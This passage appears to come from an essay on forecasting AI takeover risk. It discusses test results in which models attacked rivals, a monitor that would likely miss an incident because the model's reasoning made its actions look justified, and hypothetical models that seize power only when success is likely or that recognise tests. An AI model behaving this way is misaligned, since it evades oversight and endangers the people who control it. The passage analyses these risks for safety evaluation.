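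The rate of four in 481 million is low partly because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. In UK AISI's test, where models had both, the rate for Mythos 5 was nine in 43. The reviewer could also have missed cases in the transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

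### From current models to later ones

Even a test that no model could recognise as a test might reveal little about what an AI would do with much more power. The AI in the earlier example attacks its rivals only if its chance of winning is above 80%. A current model with that rule would presumably have almost no chance of winning, so it would leave others free, as would a model that valued their freedom. Both would pass the test, so the result would not change anyone's credence in lockout.

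Testers can simulate giving the model overwhelming power, but this makes the test easier to recognise. A model that knows it runs on a company's servers has good reason to doubt that it has suddenly gained control of a country's power grid.

Training may change as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. A later system might also learn mainly by competing with other AIs, or spend years on a single project, and acquire aims that short tests of its predecessors could not have revealed.

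A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how likely the evidence is to carry over. Suppose the strict test has lowered his credence that a current model wants lockout from 1/3 to 1/9. He thinks there is a 50% chance that a future system will be similar enough for the result to apply, and if it isn't, he would go back to 1/3. His credence that the future system wants lockout is then 0.5 × 1/9 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 22%. If he thinks the chance that the result applies is only 10%, his credence is about 31%, close to the prior of 1/3.
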